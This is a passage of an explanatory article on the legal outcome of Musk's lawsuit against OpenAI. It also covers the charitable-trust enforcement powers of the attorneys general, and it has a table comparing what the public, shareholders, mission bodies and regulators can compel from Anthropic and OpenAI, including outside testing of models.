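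Musk's first difficulty was standing. A donor normally can't sue a charity over how it uses a gift unless the donor kept some right when giving it. California's attorney general declined to join the case. OpenAI also argued that Musk couldn't sue over money that had reached it through intermediaries, including a donor-advised fund (an account at another charity from which a donor recommends grants).

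In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and sent the case to trial. She reasoned that many people give through intermediaries and that closing the courts to them would leave many charitable trusts without an enforcer. The ruling helps donors who have evidence that they attached conditions to their gifts, but it doesn't help people who never gave OpenAI money.

Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, five years before he sued. He has appealed.

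The court left open the main questions of whether Musk's donations had created a trust with enforceable conditions, whether OpenAI had broken them, and what a judge should do about it so long afterward. An appeals court could revive the case by finding that Musk sued in time. It could also disagree with the ruling on standing, and then even a donor who sued promptly might fail.

The time limit that defeated Musk's lawsuit doesn't bind the attorneys general in the same way. California's attorney general usually has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He would struggle to challenge OpenAI's restructuring itself because he accepted it in return for concessions, but he could sue if OpenAI didn't honor them.

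Musk's case revealed information, including Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's requests to delay a model. But Musk was asking for control and money to go back to the charity, not for outsiders to test OpenAI's models, so winning wouldn't have given him access to them.

### Who could compel what

| Who is asking | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public | Nothing | Nothing, though they can ask an attorney general to act |
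| Someone with one share | Board minutes and some board papers, usually in confidence | The same, unless they signed the right away when they got the share |
| Shareholders suing over the mission | A court's review, if they own $2 million of shares | A court's review, if they own 2 per cent while the company is private |
| The body responsible for the mission | The Trust can replace four of the seven directors | The Foundation can replace every director, and its committee can stop a release |
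| A state attorney general | No power designed to enforce the mission | Enforcement of the 2025 terms, and documents from a charity investigation |

None of the people in the first three rows could use these rights to test a model. Anthropic's directors could order managers to admit an outside evaluator, and the four directors the Trust elects could outvote the other three, but no outsider could make them vote on it.

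OpenAI's safety committee is in the strongest position. Its power to review safety practices may or may not include testing a model itself, and the contract that would settle the question is secret. But the committee can refuse to let OpenAI release a model until someone it trusts has tested it.
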